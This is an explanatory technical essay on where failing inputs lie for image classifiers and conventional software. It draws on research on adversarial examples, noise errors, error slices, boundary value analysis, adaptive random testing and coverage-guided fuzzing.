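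A theorem from 1977 shows that a fixed area of errors on a sphere is farthest from typical points when it forms a single cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, the squared coordinates of a point add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size and follows a nearly normal distribution with that standard deviation. Almost the whole surface is therefore close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. A cap that covers a fraction 1 − p of the sphere starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the equator, so a typical point is about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n away from it.

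For an error rate of 1 in 10 million, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 5.2. Dividing this by √500, or 22.4, gives a maximum average distance of about 0.23, which is consistent with the attack finding errors at 0.18. Lowering the error rate to 10⁻²⁰ raises the maximum only to about 0.4.

The argument fails in low dimensions. On a three-dimensional sphere with a diameter of 2, a cap covering one ten-millionth of the surface is a tiny spot, and a random point is on average about 1.33 away from it. Errors can then be both rare and far from almost every input. In the experiments, the attack found no errors below 100 dimensions, although Gilmer and colleagues point out that it may have missed some.

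They also trained 60 networks of three very different designs, including an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, on varying amounts of data. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theorem's maximum. A different design would therefore have increased that distance only slightly unless it also made fewer errors.

### Errors in random noise

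A similar calculation connects adversarial examples with mistakes on noisy images, which are much easier to measure. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered a clean image and many copies of it, each with random normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. Suppose the classifier gets a fraction μ of the copies wrong. If its decision boundary is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

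−σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With a 1% error rate on noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions, so a noisy copy is typically 5.54 away from the original. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than the errors found with random noise.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks don't have, but its predictions were close for most test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts an image misclassified as a poodle at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. The errors from noise and from the attack lay in the same failure region. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so the flat boundary is a rough approximation.

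As with the curve drawings, these failures are inside the training distribution only if the developers trained the network on noisy images. Even then, they may be common. One CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of new noisy images.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far a typical noisy copy of an image can be from an error, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. If a fraction μ of the copies fail, and μ is below one half, at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Ford and colleagues found that five networks came close to this limit.

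### Does the bound apply to photographs?

Both theorems depend on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly every input is close to any set of inputs that has substantial probability. This may not hold for natural images, because they vary widely in a few directions and very little in most others.

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They marked off the 1% of images at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. If a classifier failed only on those images, the average distance from an image to the nearest error would be 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3, much smaller than the geometry of the data required.

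The same holds for CIFAR-10. According to *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), concentration alone would allow a classifier to withstand a standard pixel attack on more than 93.7% of images. The best classifier that Zhang and Evans (2021) compared with such limits in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* did so on 66%.

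*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of dimension using larger pictures. The researchers shrank photographs of seeds and food, along with AI-generated images, to several sizes and trained 192 networks on them. When they enclosed each class of images in a box, the box's volume fell at least exponentially as the number of pixels rose. As a result, an earlier theorem's lower bound on the probability of adversarial examples falls below zero, so the theorem can't show that they are inevitable here.

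Attacks nevertheless became easier as resolution increased, in the sense that fainter changes were enough. The mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a classifier built on CLIP on 90% of the seed images fell about tenfold as image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the straight-line distance to the altered image, the kind of distance used in Gilmer's theorem, roughly doubled. The attacks could also leave the data manifold, so they don't show that failures inside the distribution become more common at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry or from the design of the networks.

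### Rendered objects with known cameras and lights

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) looked directly for failures inside the distribution. They used computer graphics to render about half a million images of objects from 11 categories. For each image, they chose the camera's position, direction, tilt and field of view, and the colours and positions of up to four lights, at random from fixed ranges. The test images came from the same distribution.

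Initial plots of the camera settings for the misclassified images showed errors spread out with no clear pattern. The networks did no worse on upside-down objects or unusual viewpoints, although people find these harder. The camera settings followed a known, even distribution, so an even spread of errors suggests an even failure rate. Each plot covered only one kind of camera setting, though, so a pattern that depended on two together, such as a close camera pointing off to one side, could have gone unnoticed.

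They then searched for failures near images that the networks had classified correctly. The search tries several slightly different camera settings, keeps those that make the network least confident in the right answer, and draws the next candidates from around them. It stops at the first error or after 15 rounds. For ResNet18, a common image network, it found a failure near 71% of the images, after moving the camera settings by an average of 1.83% of their range. When it changed the lights instead, it found a failure near 42% of the images, with an average change of 6.52%.

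These results show that errors can be very close to ordinary, correctly classified images without any artificial noise. They are weaker evidence about rare failures, because none of the networks was very accurate:

| Network | Accuracy on new images of the training objects | Images with a failure nearby | Average change in camera settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% |
| DeIT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% |
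| DeIT Distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% |
| Anti-Aliased Network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% |

ResNet18 was wrong on a quarter of randomly chosen images. If every image near the starting point had an independent 25% chance of failing, a search that tried just 15 of them would succeed about 99% of the time. Only 71% of searches succeeded, which suggests that the errors were clustered, with larger areas without errors between them. In the table, more accurate networks generally had fewer failures nearby. Kindermans and Staats's far more accurate curve classifier lost only about four percentage points under attacks on its generator's parameters. It is therefore uncertain how much of Madan's result would hold for a network that rarely fails.

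Madan and colleagues also applied their search to ImageNet photographs, using a model that predicts how a scene would look from a slightly different position. Small shifts in viewpoint caused both ResNet18 and CLIP to misclassify images. They caution that these images are only approximately in-distribution, because the model that generates the new views can make mistakes.

### Errors beside the class border

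Madan and colleagues studied accurate networks on a simpler task, in which every coordinate of an input is a random number between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. The networks were more than 99% accurate, yet the search found an error near almost every correctly classified point unless the training set was very large. Preventing this took almost a hundred times as many training points in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough.

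The errors were all close to the border of the class. A path from a correctly classified point towards an error passes through correct answers, then a band of errors, and then leaves the range of that class. The density is uniform throughout this range, so the errors are inside the distribution by density. Measured by distance to the class border, however, they are at the edge, next to where the support for that class ends. The spheres are a cleaner example of interior failures because they have no such border.

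When Madan and colleagues added 20,000 of the errors to 100,000 training points in 100 dimensions and retrained, the search still found an error every time. For Stutz and colleagues' networks, which classified letters from known fonts, training on attacks that stayed on the manifold did lower ordinary test error, especially when training images were scarce. The starting weights also mattered. In 20 dimensions, one network had few failures near its correct answers, and it still had few when retrained on new data from the same starting weights. With the original data and different starting weights, the search found an error 99% of the time.

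Madan and colleagues take their results as support for the theory that in high dimensions most inputs are close to a true class boundary, so a slightly misplaced learned boundary produces errors near each of them. The results on the simple task fit this theory well. They acknowledge that they couldn't draw the same kind of plot for the rendered objects, because it is hard to say where one object category ends and another begins.

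For photographs, disagreement among human labellers can substitute for distance to the class border. Zhang and Evans used a dataset in which several people had labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They scored each image's uncertainty as 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 1 if another label is just as popular.

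The average ambiguity score was below 0.1 for all images and between 0.17 and 0.23 for images that the leading attack-resistant classifiers got wrong. More accurate classifiers tended to make their errors on more ambiguous images. These results support the view that errors lie near the class border, but an average of about 0.2 means that many errors were on images people found clear.

In one experiment, Zhang and Evans let a classifier skip the ambiguous images, which were the 2% with scores above 0.7. Its accuracy rose from 89.7% on all images to 90.3% on the rest. These figures imply that it was wrong on about 40% of the 200 ambiguous images. But those images accounted for only about 80 of its roughly 1,030 errors, so a tester who looked only at them would miss more than nine tenths of the errors.

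### Natural photographs that fool classifiers

Unaltered photographs can cause errors as reliably as adversarial attacks. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 such photographs. DenseNet-121, a standard network, classified only about 2% of them correctly, although such networks usually score above 90% on ordinary pictures from the same 200 classes. People classify about 90% of the ImageNet-A images correctly, according to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026).

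Some errors have an obvious source in the training data. Classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. One labelled a candle as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the picture had no pumpkin. Other errors appeared or disappeared with small changes in the scene, as in Madan's experiments. The labels for different frames of a swimming alligator included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

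These photographs are real, but Hendrycks and colleagues say they come from a distribution unlike ImageNet's training distribution and show complications from the "long tail" of possible scenes. ImageNet's own test pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups. If the team had searched only among those, the first round of filtering would have left some classes with no images. A photograph of a toaster in translucent shrink wrap lies on the data manifold because it is natural, but it has low density among ImageNet's pictures of toasters.

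The way the team chose the images also prevents anyone from calculating a failure rate. They downloaded 81,413 pictures of dragonflies, reduced them to 8,925 with a basic filter and to 1,452 with an automatic shortlist, and selected 80 by hand. A picture remained in the collection only if two versions of a network called ResNet-50 misclassified it on all ten crops. The 2% score therefore shows that different networks fail on many of the same kinds of image, but it does not measure how often they would fail on a user's photograph.

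Training against pixel attacks did little to correct these errors. It raised one network's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 1.31% to 2.69%, but lowered that network's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89.22% to 81.88%. Defences against failures off the manifold may therefore do little to reduce failures on natural images. Larger networks did somewhat better on ImageNet-A, with accuracy rising from 1.9% for a ResNet with 34 layers to 6.1% for one with 152 layers.

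### Errors concentrated in subgroups

A classifier can have a low error rate overall and still fail often on a recognisable kind of input. Researchers call such a group an error slice. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the usual definition: a group S is an error slice if

E[ℓ | S] − E[ℓ] > τ,

where ℓ is the loss on an input, E denotes an average and τ is a threshold that the tester chooses. The definition includes nothing about density, so a slice may be rare or very common. In medical imaging, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) gives the angle of a scan and the demographics of the patients as examples of what the images in a slice may share. A hospital may take scans from a particular angle every day.

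Suppose 10% of a hospital's scans come from one angle and a classifier gets 8% of those wrong, compared with 0.5% of the others. Its overall error rate is only 1.25%, but 64% of its errors come from that angle. These failures are in an ordinary part of the deployment distribution, and a red team that looked for damaged or bizarre scans would miss them. If the angle accounted for only one scan in 1,000, the same failure rate would produce less than 2% of all errors.

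Several recent tools search for slices automatically. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) generate visual attributes suited to a task and search combinations of them for high error rates. They also predict slices missing from the developer's validation images, and report that their method helps repair the models. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) ranks slices by a score that combines their error rate and size. It also corrects for mistakes in the automatic image descriptions, which can hide a real weakness.

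These tools can find only slices that their attributes describe, and with many attributes some slices will look bad by chance. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, taken up to three at a time, define 9,920 slices. If each slice had 50 images and a true error rate of 1.25%, about 35 slices would still show an error rate of 8% or more. Before treating a slice as a real weakness, a developer needs to test it on new images of the same kind.

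## Where software faults put their failing inputs

A failure in ordinary software usually comes from a few lines of code, and an engineer who finds those lines can work out which inputs cause it. In an image classifier that labels a candle as a jack-o'-lantern, nobody can locate the part responsible for the error.

### How a coding mistake becomes a set of inputs

Software engineers call a mistake in the code a fault and the wrong behaviour it causes a failure. A faulty program may still handle nearly every input correctly. *Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions* (Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin, 1991) explains this with three conditions that an input must meet to cause a failure. The input has to make the program run the faulty code, that code has to produce a wrong value, and the wrong value has to reach the output. An engineer who knows the fault can derive the failing inputs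 by tracing the paths through the program.

Suppose a program prices parcels by distance and by weight in whole kilograms, with a lower rate for parcels of up to 20 kg:

```
if weight < 20                    (should be: weight <= 20)
    price = 5 + distance / 100
else
    price = 12 + distance / 100
```

The program runs the comparison for every parcel, but the result is wrong only at exactly 20 kg, where the program charges 7 too much at any distance. On a chart of weight against distance, the failing inputs form a thin strip.

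A wrong formula fails over a wider area:

```
if weight <= 20 and distance <= 100
    price = 5                     (should be: price = 6)
```

This program undercharges for every light parcel on a short route, so the failing inputs fill a solid block. A programmer can also forget a special case:

```
leap_year = (year mod 4 = 0)      (missing: the rule for century years)
```

A program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is wrong about 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. It is right about every year in between, so its failing inputs are isolated points.

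F. T. Chan and colleagues named these shapes the strip, block and point patterns in 1996, and thought that strips and blocks were probably more common than points. The categories are loose enough that *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) treats a circular region as a block and a narrow ellipse as a strip. Failures in a point pattern can be frequent. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that uses the wrong formula whenever its two whole-number inputs are both divisible by 4. The failing inputs are scattered over a regular grid and make up about one pair in sixteen.

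A tester can't tell from the pattern alone whether failing inputs have low density in the deployment distribution. The code puts the strip at 20 kg, but customers determine how many parcels fall in it. If they fill their boxes to the limit to get the lower rate, 20 kg could be the most common weight.

### Testing beside the limits

Software testers make a similar assumption that failures lie at the edge. In boundary value analysis, which Glenford Myers described in 1979, a tester divides the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then tests values on either side of each boundary. According to *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto, 2022), the method relies on the intuition that developers are more likely to make mistakes where the treatment of inputs should change. For the parcel program, the tester would try 20 and 21 kg. A related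 method, equivalence partitioning, uses the same groups but accepts any value from each. A tester who chose 8 and 35 kg would be following this method correctly but would miss the fault in the comparison.

The best evidence for testing at boundaries comes from an aircraft system with about 20,000 lines of code. Reid (1997), in *Software Component Testing*, took real faults from the system's failure reports and found every input that would trigger each one. He then worked out every set of tests that each testing method allows and calculated the chance that such a set would include a failing input. His results therefore don't depend on which values a tester happened to choose, as those of earlier experiments did.

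Boundary value analysis detected a fault with an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.33 for equivalence partitioning. Boundary value analysis used more tests per module (13.6 against 7.6), but the extra tests don't explain the gap, since random testing needed about 50,000 tests per module to do as well. Eight random tests were enough to match equivalence partitioning. This surprised Reid, although earlier comparisons of partition and random testing had suggested the same.

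These figures suggest that the faults had very different failure rates. Eight random tests have a 33% chance of finding a fault that causes failures on 5% of inputs, while 50,000 random tests have a 79% chance of finding one that causes failures on about 3 inputs in 100,000. The system probably had some faults that almost any set of tests would catch, and others that caused failures on very few inputs, often next to a boundary.

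Reid later found that incorrect settings in the original test equipment had hidden three faults that almost any method should have caught. Without those three, the average for boundary value analysis was 0.75, while the average for equivalence partitioning fell to 0.16. Judging by the size of these changes, the study covered only about 15 to 20 faults, all from one system.

The system's developers had also already run every branch of the code at least once. Such tests tend to catch faults that cause failures throughout a block of inputs, because any input that takes the faulty branch will reveal them. They can easily miss faults that cause failures only in a narrow strip of inputs beside the boundary set by a comparison. Reid's faults had survived this testing, so they may have been unusually concentrated at boundaries. His results are good evidence that boundary tests add value to branch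 testing, but weaker evidence that most software faults lie at boundaries.

### Boundaries in the middle of the distribution

The boundaries in boundary value analysis separate one program behaviour from another, so they are edges only in the sense of true class boundaries. Such a boundary can lie where inputs are most common. For example, an income tax threshold may be close to the average income.

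Dobslaw and colleagues give the example of a widely copied piece of code that converts a number of bytes into text such as "2.1 kB". The code has a well-known bug. It chooses the unit before it rounds the number, so a file of 999,999 bytes comes out as "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB". The failing inputs are right beside the boundary between kilobytes and megabytes, but a one-megabyte file is not unusual.

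Boundaries can also be at the extremes of what a program accepts. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (Dobslaw, de Oliveira Neto and Feldt, 2020) examines the date library of the programming language Julia. The library reports its latest possible date as 31 December of a year about 252 trillion years from now. Yet it accepts the following day, and when given 31 December of a still later year, it returns 28 as the day of the month. Ordinary users will never enter such a date, but an attacker might, or a corrupted file might contain one.

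Both bugs are failures at a boundary, and a tester using boundary value analysis would find both, but only the Julia bug supports looking among extreme inputs. Reid's result has the same limitation as the evidence about red teaming. It shows that testing is effective where the required behaviour changes, but his averages don't show how often pilots and sensors produce such inputs in flight.

### A large defect that the inputs avoid

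A fault can also make a program fail over a large area in the middle of the input range and still go unnoticed for a long time. Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied two programs from an experiment in which separate teams wrote software to shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings became dangerous. For each of 30 known defects, he started from a failing input, varied two of its values at a time, and plotted where the program failed. All 30 defects occupied contiguous regions, which he called blobs, although many were angular and elongated.

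These shapes come from the structure of the programs, which calculated the reactor's power from several readings. Many combinations of readings give the same power, so a fault that affects a narrow range of power levels causes failures in a slanting band of readings, none of which has to be extreme. Later steps can cut pieces out of the band. For example, the programs raised an alarm if any of several readings was out of range, so a correct alarm from one reading could hide a missing alarm from another. If the earlier calculations are complicated, a single fault can produce several separate failure regions.

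One defect had a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 when Bishop chose the inputs at random, but its failures filled some of his plots completely. The defect depended on only one or two inputs, so when those had failing values, the program failed whatever the other inputs were, as in the earlier example with 1,000 coordinates.

Bishop acknowledges that the programs were fairly simple and that developers had caught many of the defects, which were large, before release, so the faults that remain in finished software may be smaller. But programmers made the faults in the study by accident, so they are better evidence about the shape of failure regions than faults that researchers insert on purpose.

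The shape of a defect matters most when inputs change gradually, as a reactor's temperature does. When Bishop drew every input independently, the chance of failure was the same on every cycle. When he instead changed each input by a small random step between cycles, the overall failure rate was almost the same, but the failures came in bursts with long gaps between them.

In one simulation, the defect occupied 10% of the input range and the inputs moved by at most 3% of the range per cycle. If the inputs had been independent, the program would have worked for an average of nine cycles between failures. With the small steps, it averaged more than 100. After it had survived 100 cycles, the expected further wait was more than 1,000 cycles, and this eventually rose to more than 5,000.

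The wait grows because a program that has just recovered from a failure is still right next to the defect, and may well step back into it. If it hasn't done so after 100 cycles, its inputs have probably drifted away. To fail again, they have to return to a thin layer around the defect, one step thick, and then move inwards. The chance of this depends on the surface area of the defect more than on its volume. Bishop found that the eventual wait is roughly proportional to

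1 / (A s²),

where A is the surface area of the defect and s is the size of a step. Halving the step makes the wait about four times as long.

A program can therefore run successfully for thousands of cycles even if a defect covers a tenth of its input range. Bishop placed the defects in these simulations at the centre of the range, away from its edges. He also warned that failures become more likely when conditions change quickly, for instance when a pilot aborts a landing. An investigator might then blame the unusual conditions, even if the failing input was ordinary and the sudden change only made the program reach it sooner. Bishop suggested that testers could use larger steps than normal, so that the inputs cross the whole range in less time.

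### Ordinary values in a bad combination

Some faults cause a failure only when several variables have particular values at the same time. A word processor might crash only when someone prints in landscape format, on both sides, at reduced size and with comments showing. If each setting applies to one print job in ten, independently of the others, the crash occurs in one job in 10,000. A tester who changes only one default setting per test will never see the crash, however extreme the value.

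*Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports how many variables such failures involved in six studies. The studies covered medical devices, a web browser, a web server, a NASA database, network security software and a module for avoiding aircraft collisions. The most complicated failure in each study involved between four and six variables. The faults occurred naturally in every study except the one on aircraft collisions, where researchers inserted them.

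These results justify combinatorial testing, in which a small set of tests covers every combination of values for, say, any four variables. A program with 20 yes-or-no settings has more than a million possible configurations. There are 77,520 ways to choose four of the settings and give each a value, but a single test covers 4,845 of them. A tester can therefore cover them all with a tiny fraction of the configurations.

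The NIST figures show that failures can depend on combinations of values, so each value on its own may be ordinary. They don't show how often this happens, because they include the number of variables involved but not how common each value was in use. One of the values in a four-variable combination could be extreme. NIST also describes its evidence as inconclusive, and a failure that requires particular values of ten variables is less likely to occur and therefore to be recorded.

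Whether a bad combination counts as an edge case depends on how the tester describes it. A tester might call the combination in the printing example an edge case in the low-density sense because it is rare, but any other combination of four such settings is just as rare. If most print jobs use some uncommon combination of settings, a tester can't find the faulty combination by looking for rare ones.

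### Adaptive random testing

If failing inputs form regions, passing inputs do too. A passing test is therefore some evidence that nearby inputs would also pass, so the next test should be farther away. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) turned this idea into a search method that works without knowing the code or guessing where the failures are.

The method starts with one random test. For each further test, it generates a fixed number of random candidates and measures how far each one is from the nearest test already run. It then runs the candidate for which that distance is greatest, and repeats the process until a test fails. In symbols, if the previous tests are t₁ to tₙ, it picks the candidate c with the largest value of

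min dist(c, tᵢ), taken over i = 1, …, n.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit of spreading tests out with a program that should check whether x + y is greater than 4 but checks whether it is greater than 3. Both inputs range from 0 to 10, and the failing inputs form a diagonal strip that covers 3.5% of the square. A test at (2.2, 2.2) just misses the strip, and a second at (2.1, 2.1) misses it too. The second test is largely wasted because it is so close to the first.

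Researchers tried adaptive random testing on 12 published numerical programs, with ten candidates per step. The programs had between 30 and 200 statements, and the researchers had inserted small errors into each, such as a wrong operator or constant. Failure rates ranged from about 3 to 18 in 10,000. In nine of the programs, adaptive random testing needed between 34% and 52% fewer tests than ordinary random testing to find the first failure. It needed 11% fewer in another program and under 2% fewer in the remaining two.

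The savings in most of these programs are good indirect evidence that failing inputs were clustered, but they don't show that the clusters were in the interior. Choosing the most distant candidate tends to favour the borders of the input range, because a candidate there has earlier tests on only one side. This matters more when a program takes more inputs. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, half of uniformly random points are already within about 0.034 of a face. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes checking for this bias by dividing the number of tests in the outer part of the range by the number in the central part.

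Huang and colleagues reviewed 140 papers on the method. The method works best when the failure rate is low, there are few input variables, and the failing inputs form a few compact regions. Researchers mostly tested it under some of these conditions. Of the 73 papers that simulated numerical inputs, 96% used two-dimensional inputs, and no more than four papers tested any particular number of dimensions above four. By the end of 2017, only 12 studies had used the method to find real faults, while more than 55 had used artificial faults.

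### The cost of spreading tests out

Using fewer tests helps only if choosing each one takes little time. Arcuri and Briand (2011) argued in *Adaptive random testing* that the method is too slow for most practical purposes. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 mutants, which are program copies that each contain one small deliberate mistake. They also criticised earlier studies for using faults with unrealistically high failure rates.

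Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024), in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, describe a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. A mutant of the program, a copy with a deliberately inserted fault, failed on about 1.5 inputs in 100,000. Ordinary random testing found the fault in 10.3 milliseconds on average, and adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes. The two methods showed no statistically significant difference in the number of tests they needed, so nearly all the extra time went on calculating distances between inputs.

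A short calculation shows why this gets worse as failures become rarer. Let θ be the failure rate. Random testing needs 1/θ tests on average to find a failure. Suppose that adaptive random testing needs only half as many, n = 1/(2θ), and therefore saves n runs of the program. With k candidates per step, it has to compare all of them with every earlier test, which takes about kn²/2 distance calculations in total. It saves time only if

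time for one run / time for one distance calculation > kn/2 = k/(4θ).

With ten candidates and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, running the program has to take at least 2,500 times as long as calculating a distance. At the triangle mutant's failure rate, it has to take about 165,000 times as long. Arcuri and Briand thought this very unlikely in practice.

Spreading tests out across the input space helps a tester who can run only a few dozen, but the chance of finding a failure stays very small. With a failure rate of 1.5 in 100,000, a set of fifty random tests has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a failure, so doubling that chance would hardly matter.

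In *Testing insights* (2011), Bertrand Meyer, whose research group had developed a version of the method for object-oriented programs, agreed that testers should care about the time it takes to find faults rather than the number of tests, but he rejected evidence from mutants. He argued that the automatic changes used to make mutants resemble typing errors, while the important faults come from errors in a programmer's reasoning, and he noted that his group had found real faults in released software. He admitted knowing of no good studies on whether mutants resemble real faults. The same doubt applies to the 12 programs in the original experiment, whose errors were also artificial.

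Biagiola and colleagues later reduced the computation by replacing the individual comparisons with a running count of the short sequences, such as pairs of neighbouring letters, that have appeared in earlier tests. Their method picks the candidate that makes these counts most varied. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of tests. For the method to be worthwhile, the program has to take only about ten times as long to run as the calculation.

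They tested this on a program that checks for palindromes, with a fault that caused failures about 1.5 times in 100,000. Random testing needed about 64,000 tests to find a failure, compared with about 6,200 for the new method. Random testing was still quicker overall because the program took only microseconds to run. When the researchers added a 10-millisecond delay to each run, the new method was more than twice as fast. But it needed more tests than random testing when the failure rate was 1 in 100. This was one artificial fault in one small program, so the tenfold reduction in tests may not apply elsewhere. On six web applications, the new method reached more of the hard-to-reach functions than random testing did, but the researchers measured coverage there, not the number of faults.

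### What carries over to learned models

Image classifiers' failures also tend to form regions. A network's scores vary continuously with the pixel values, so if the wrong class leads by a clear margin on one image, all sufficiently similar images get the same wrong answer. These regions may still be very narrow in some directions, as they were for the networks that classified points on two spheres.

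A misplaced decision boundary has much the same effect as the wrong comparison in the parcel program. This fits the results for Kindermans and Staats's curve classifier, whose errors are concentrated near the true class boundary.

That boundary is hard to find. Under the parcel company's written rules, the price changes at 20 kg, so a tester knows which values to try. Nobody has written rules for which pixel values separate a cat from a dog, or which wording turns an acceptable request into a harmful one. The boundary may also depend on thousands of pixels at once, and there is no reason to expect the limit of four to six variables that NIST found in software to apply.

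Dobslaw and colleagues offer a partial substitute that requires neither written rules nor access to the code. They run a program P on two inputs a and b and calculate

d_out(P(a), P(b)) / d_in(a, b),

where d_in measures how different the inputs are and d_out how different the outputs are. A high value means that a small change in the input caused a large change in the output, so there is probably a boundary between a and b. A tester could apply the same measure to a neural network. However, it finds the places where the model's answers change, and someone still has to judge whether they should change there.

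Bishop's result should also apply to any model whose inputs change slowly. Consecutive frames from a fixed security camera are nearly identical, so a classifier might work for weeks and then get thousands of frames in a row wrong. The length of these bursts of errors depends on the size of the failure regions. In the film of a swimming alligator from *Natural Adversarial Examples*, the predicted label kept changing between frames, which suggests some regions were small.

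The objection that adaptive random testing takes too much computing time is weaker for large language models. An answer can take a second or more to generate, while comparing two lists of a thousand numbers takes around a microsecond. The ratio is about a million, well above the 165,000 that the triangle mutant would have required. A tester would therefore have time to compare each new prompt with all the earlier ones.

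Judging which prompts are close together is harder. Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that checks dates. By the usual measures of difference between texts, "2019-01-31" is closer to "2019-01-3X" than to "1998-12-24", even though the program should accept both real dates and reject the one with the X. Similarly, adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse the request while leaving almost all of the text unchanged. Spreading prompts out helps only if the distance measure places prompts that fail for the same reason near one another.

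## How fuzzers reach failing inputs

Fuzzing relies on running many quick tests, whereas adaptive random testing uses computing time to choose each test well. A fuzzer generates inputs automatically, often runs hundreds or thousands of them per second, and checks for crashes. Testers usually add a checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Looking for crashes makes failures easy to recognise but limits which ones a fuzzer can find. A program that charges the wrong price for a parcel doesn't crash, so an ordinary fuzzer would miss that fault even if it tried a failing parcel thousands of times.

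### The fuzzing loop

AFL and LibFuzzer, two widely used fuzzers, are coverage-guided, meaning they record which parts of the code each test runs. The tester first supplies some valid files, called seeds. The fuzzer picks a seed, changes it at random, for instance by flipping a few bits, and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the file. If the file reaches code that no earlier test reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds so that later changes can build on it. The fuzzer then repeats the process with another seed.

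Suppose a program reads a simple picture format:

```
read 4 bytes; if they are not "PICT", reject the file
read 1 byte: the number of colours, n
read n colours of 3 bytes each
for each remaining byte i: paint a pixel in colour i
                           (missing: reject the file if i >= n)
```

The program numbers colours from 0, so a picture with 16 colours may use the numbers 0 to 15. If a pixel has the number 200, the program reads memory past the end of its colour list.

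Random bytes start with "PICT" about once in 4.3 billion tries, or once every 50 days at 1,000 tests per second. The program correctly rejects all the others at the first check. A valid picture with 16 colours and 100 pixels is 153 bytes long. If a fuzzer replaces one of those bytes at random, it gives a pixel an impossible colour about 61% of the time, so it will probably find the fault within a couple of tries.

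Coverage feedback sometimes makes up for a missing seed. If the program compares the four letters one at a time, a file that starts with "P" gets one step further than the rest, and the fuzzer keeps it. A fuzzer that starts from any four bytes, changes one per try, and always builds on its best file needs about 4,100 tries on average to spell the whole word. If the program compares all four letters at once, a partly correct word gets no further than a wrong one, so the fuzzer has to guess the whole word.

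A fuzzer therefore finds failures with inputs that are close to valid ones. The security firm Independent Security Evaluators (2008) warns in its slides that data can be too valid to cause problems, or so invalid that the program quickly rejects it. In the example, normal software would never write a pixel with colour 200 in a 16-colour picture. The failing file is outside the support of what honest users send, but it differs from an ordinary file by only one byte. Image classifiers have no check like the one for "PICT". They label any grid of pixels, so even random noise passes through the whole network.

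Fuzzing may understate how many faults a program originally had at the centre of the input distribution. If a program crashes on ordinary pictures, users soon complain and developers fix it, so a fuzzer that starts later finds mainly the faults that ordinary use didn't reveal.

### Random bytes, altered files and generated files

Fuzzers that alter real files miss features that those files lack. In the 2007 talk *How smart is Intelligent Fuzzing*, Miller compared altering existing PNG images with generating new ones from the format's written specification. Generation performed up to 76% better.

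A fuzzer that alters real files can miss the code for features those files lack. A PNG file, for example, consists of chunks, whose types include text comments and the time of the last change. Slides for the talk from Independent Security Evaluators (2007), where Miller worked, list four chunk types that didn't appear in files found in the wild. The code for reading those four types, which altering real files leaves untested, amounts to 76% of the code needed for a minimal PNG file. A fuzzer that generates files can include the rare chunks as often as the tester likes. The comparison covers only PNG and measures code reached, so it doesn't show how many bugs were in that code.

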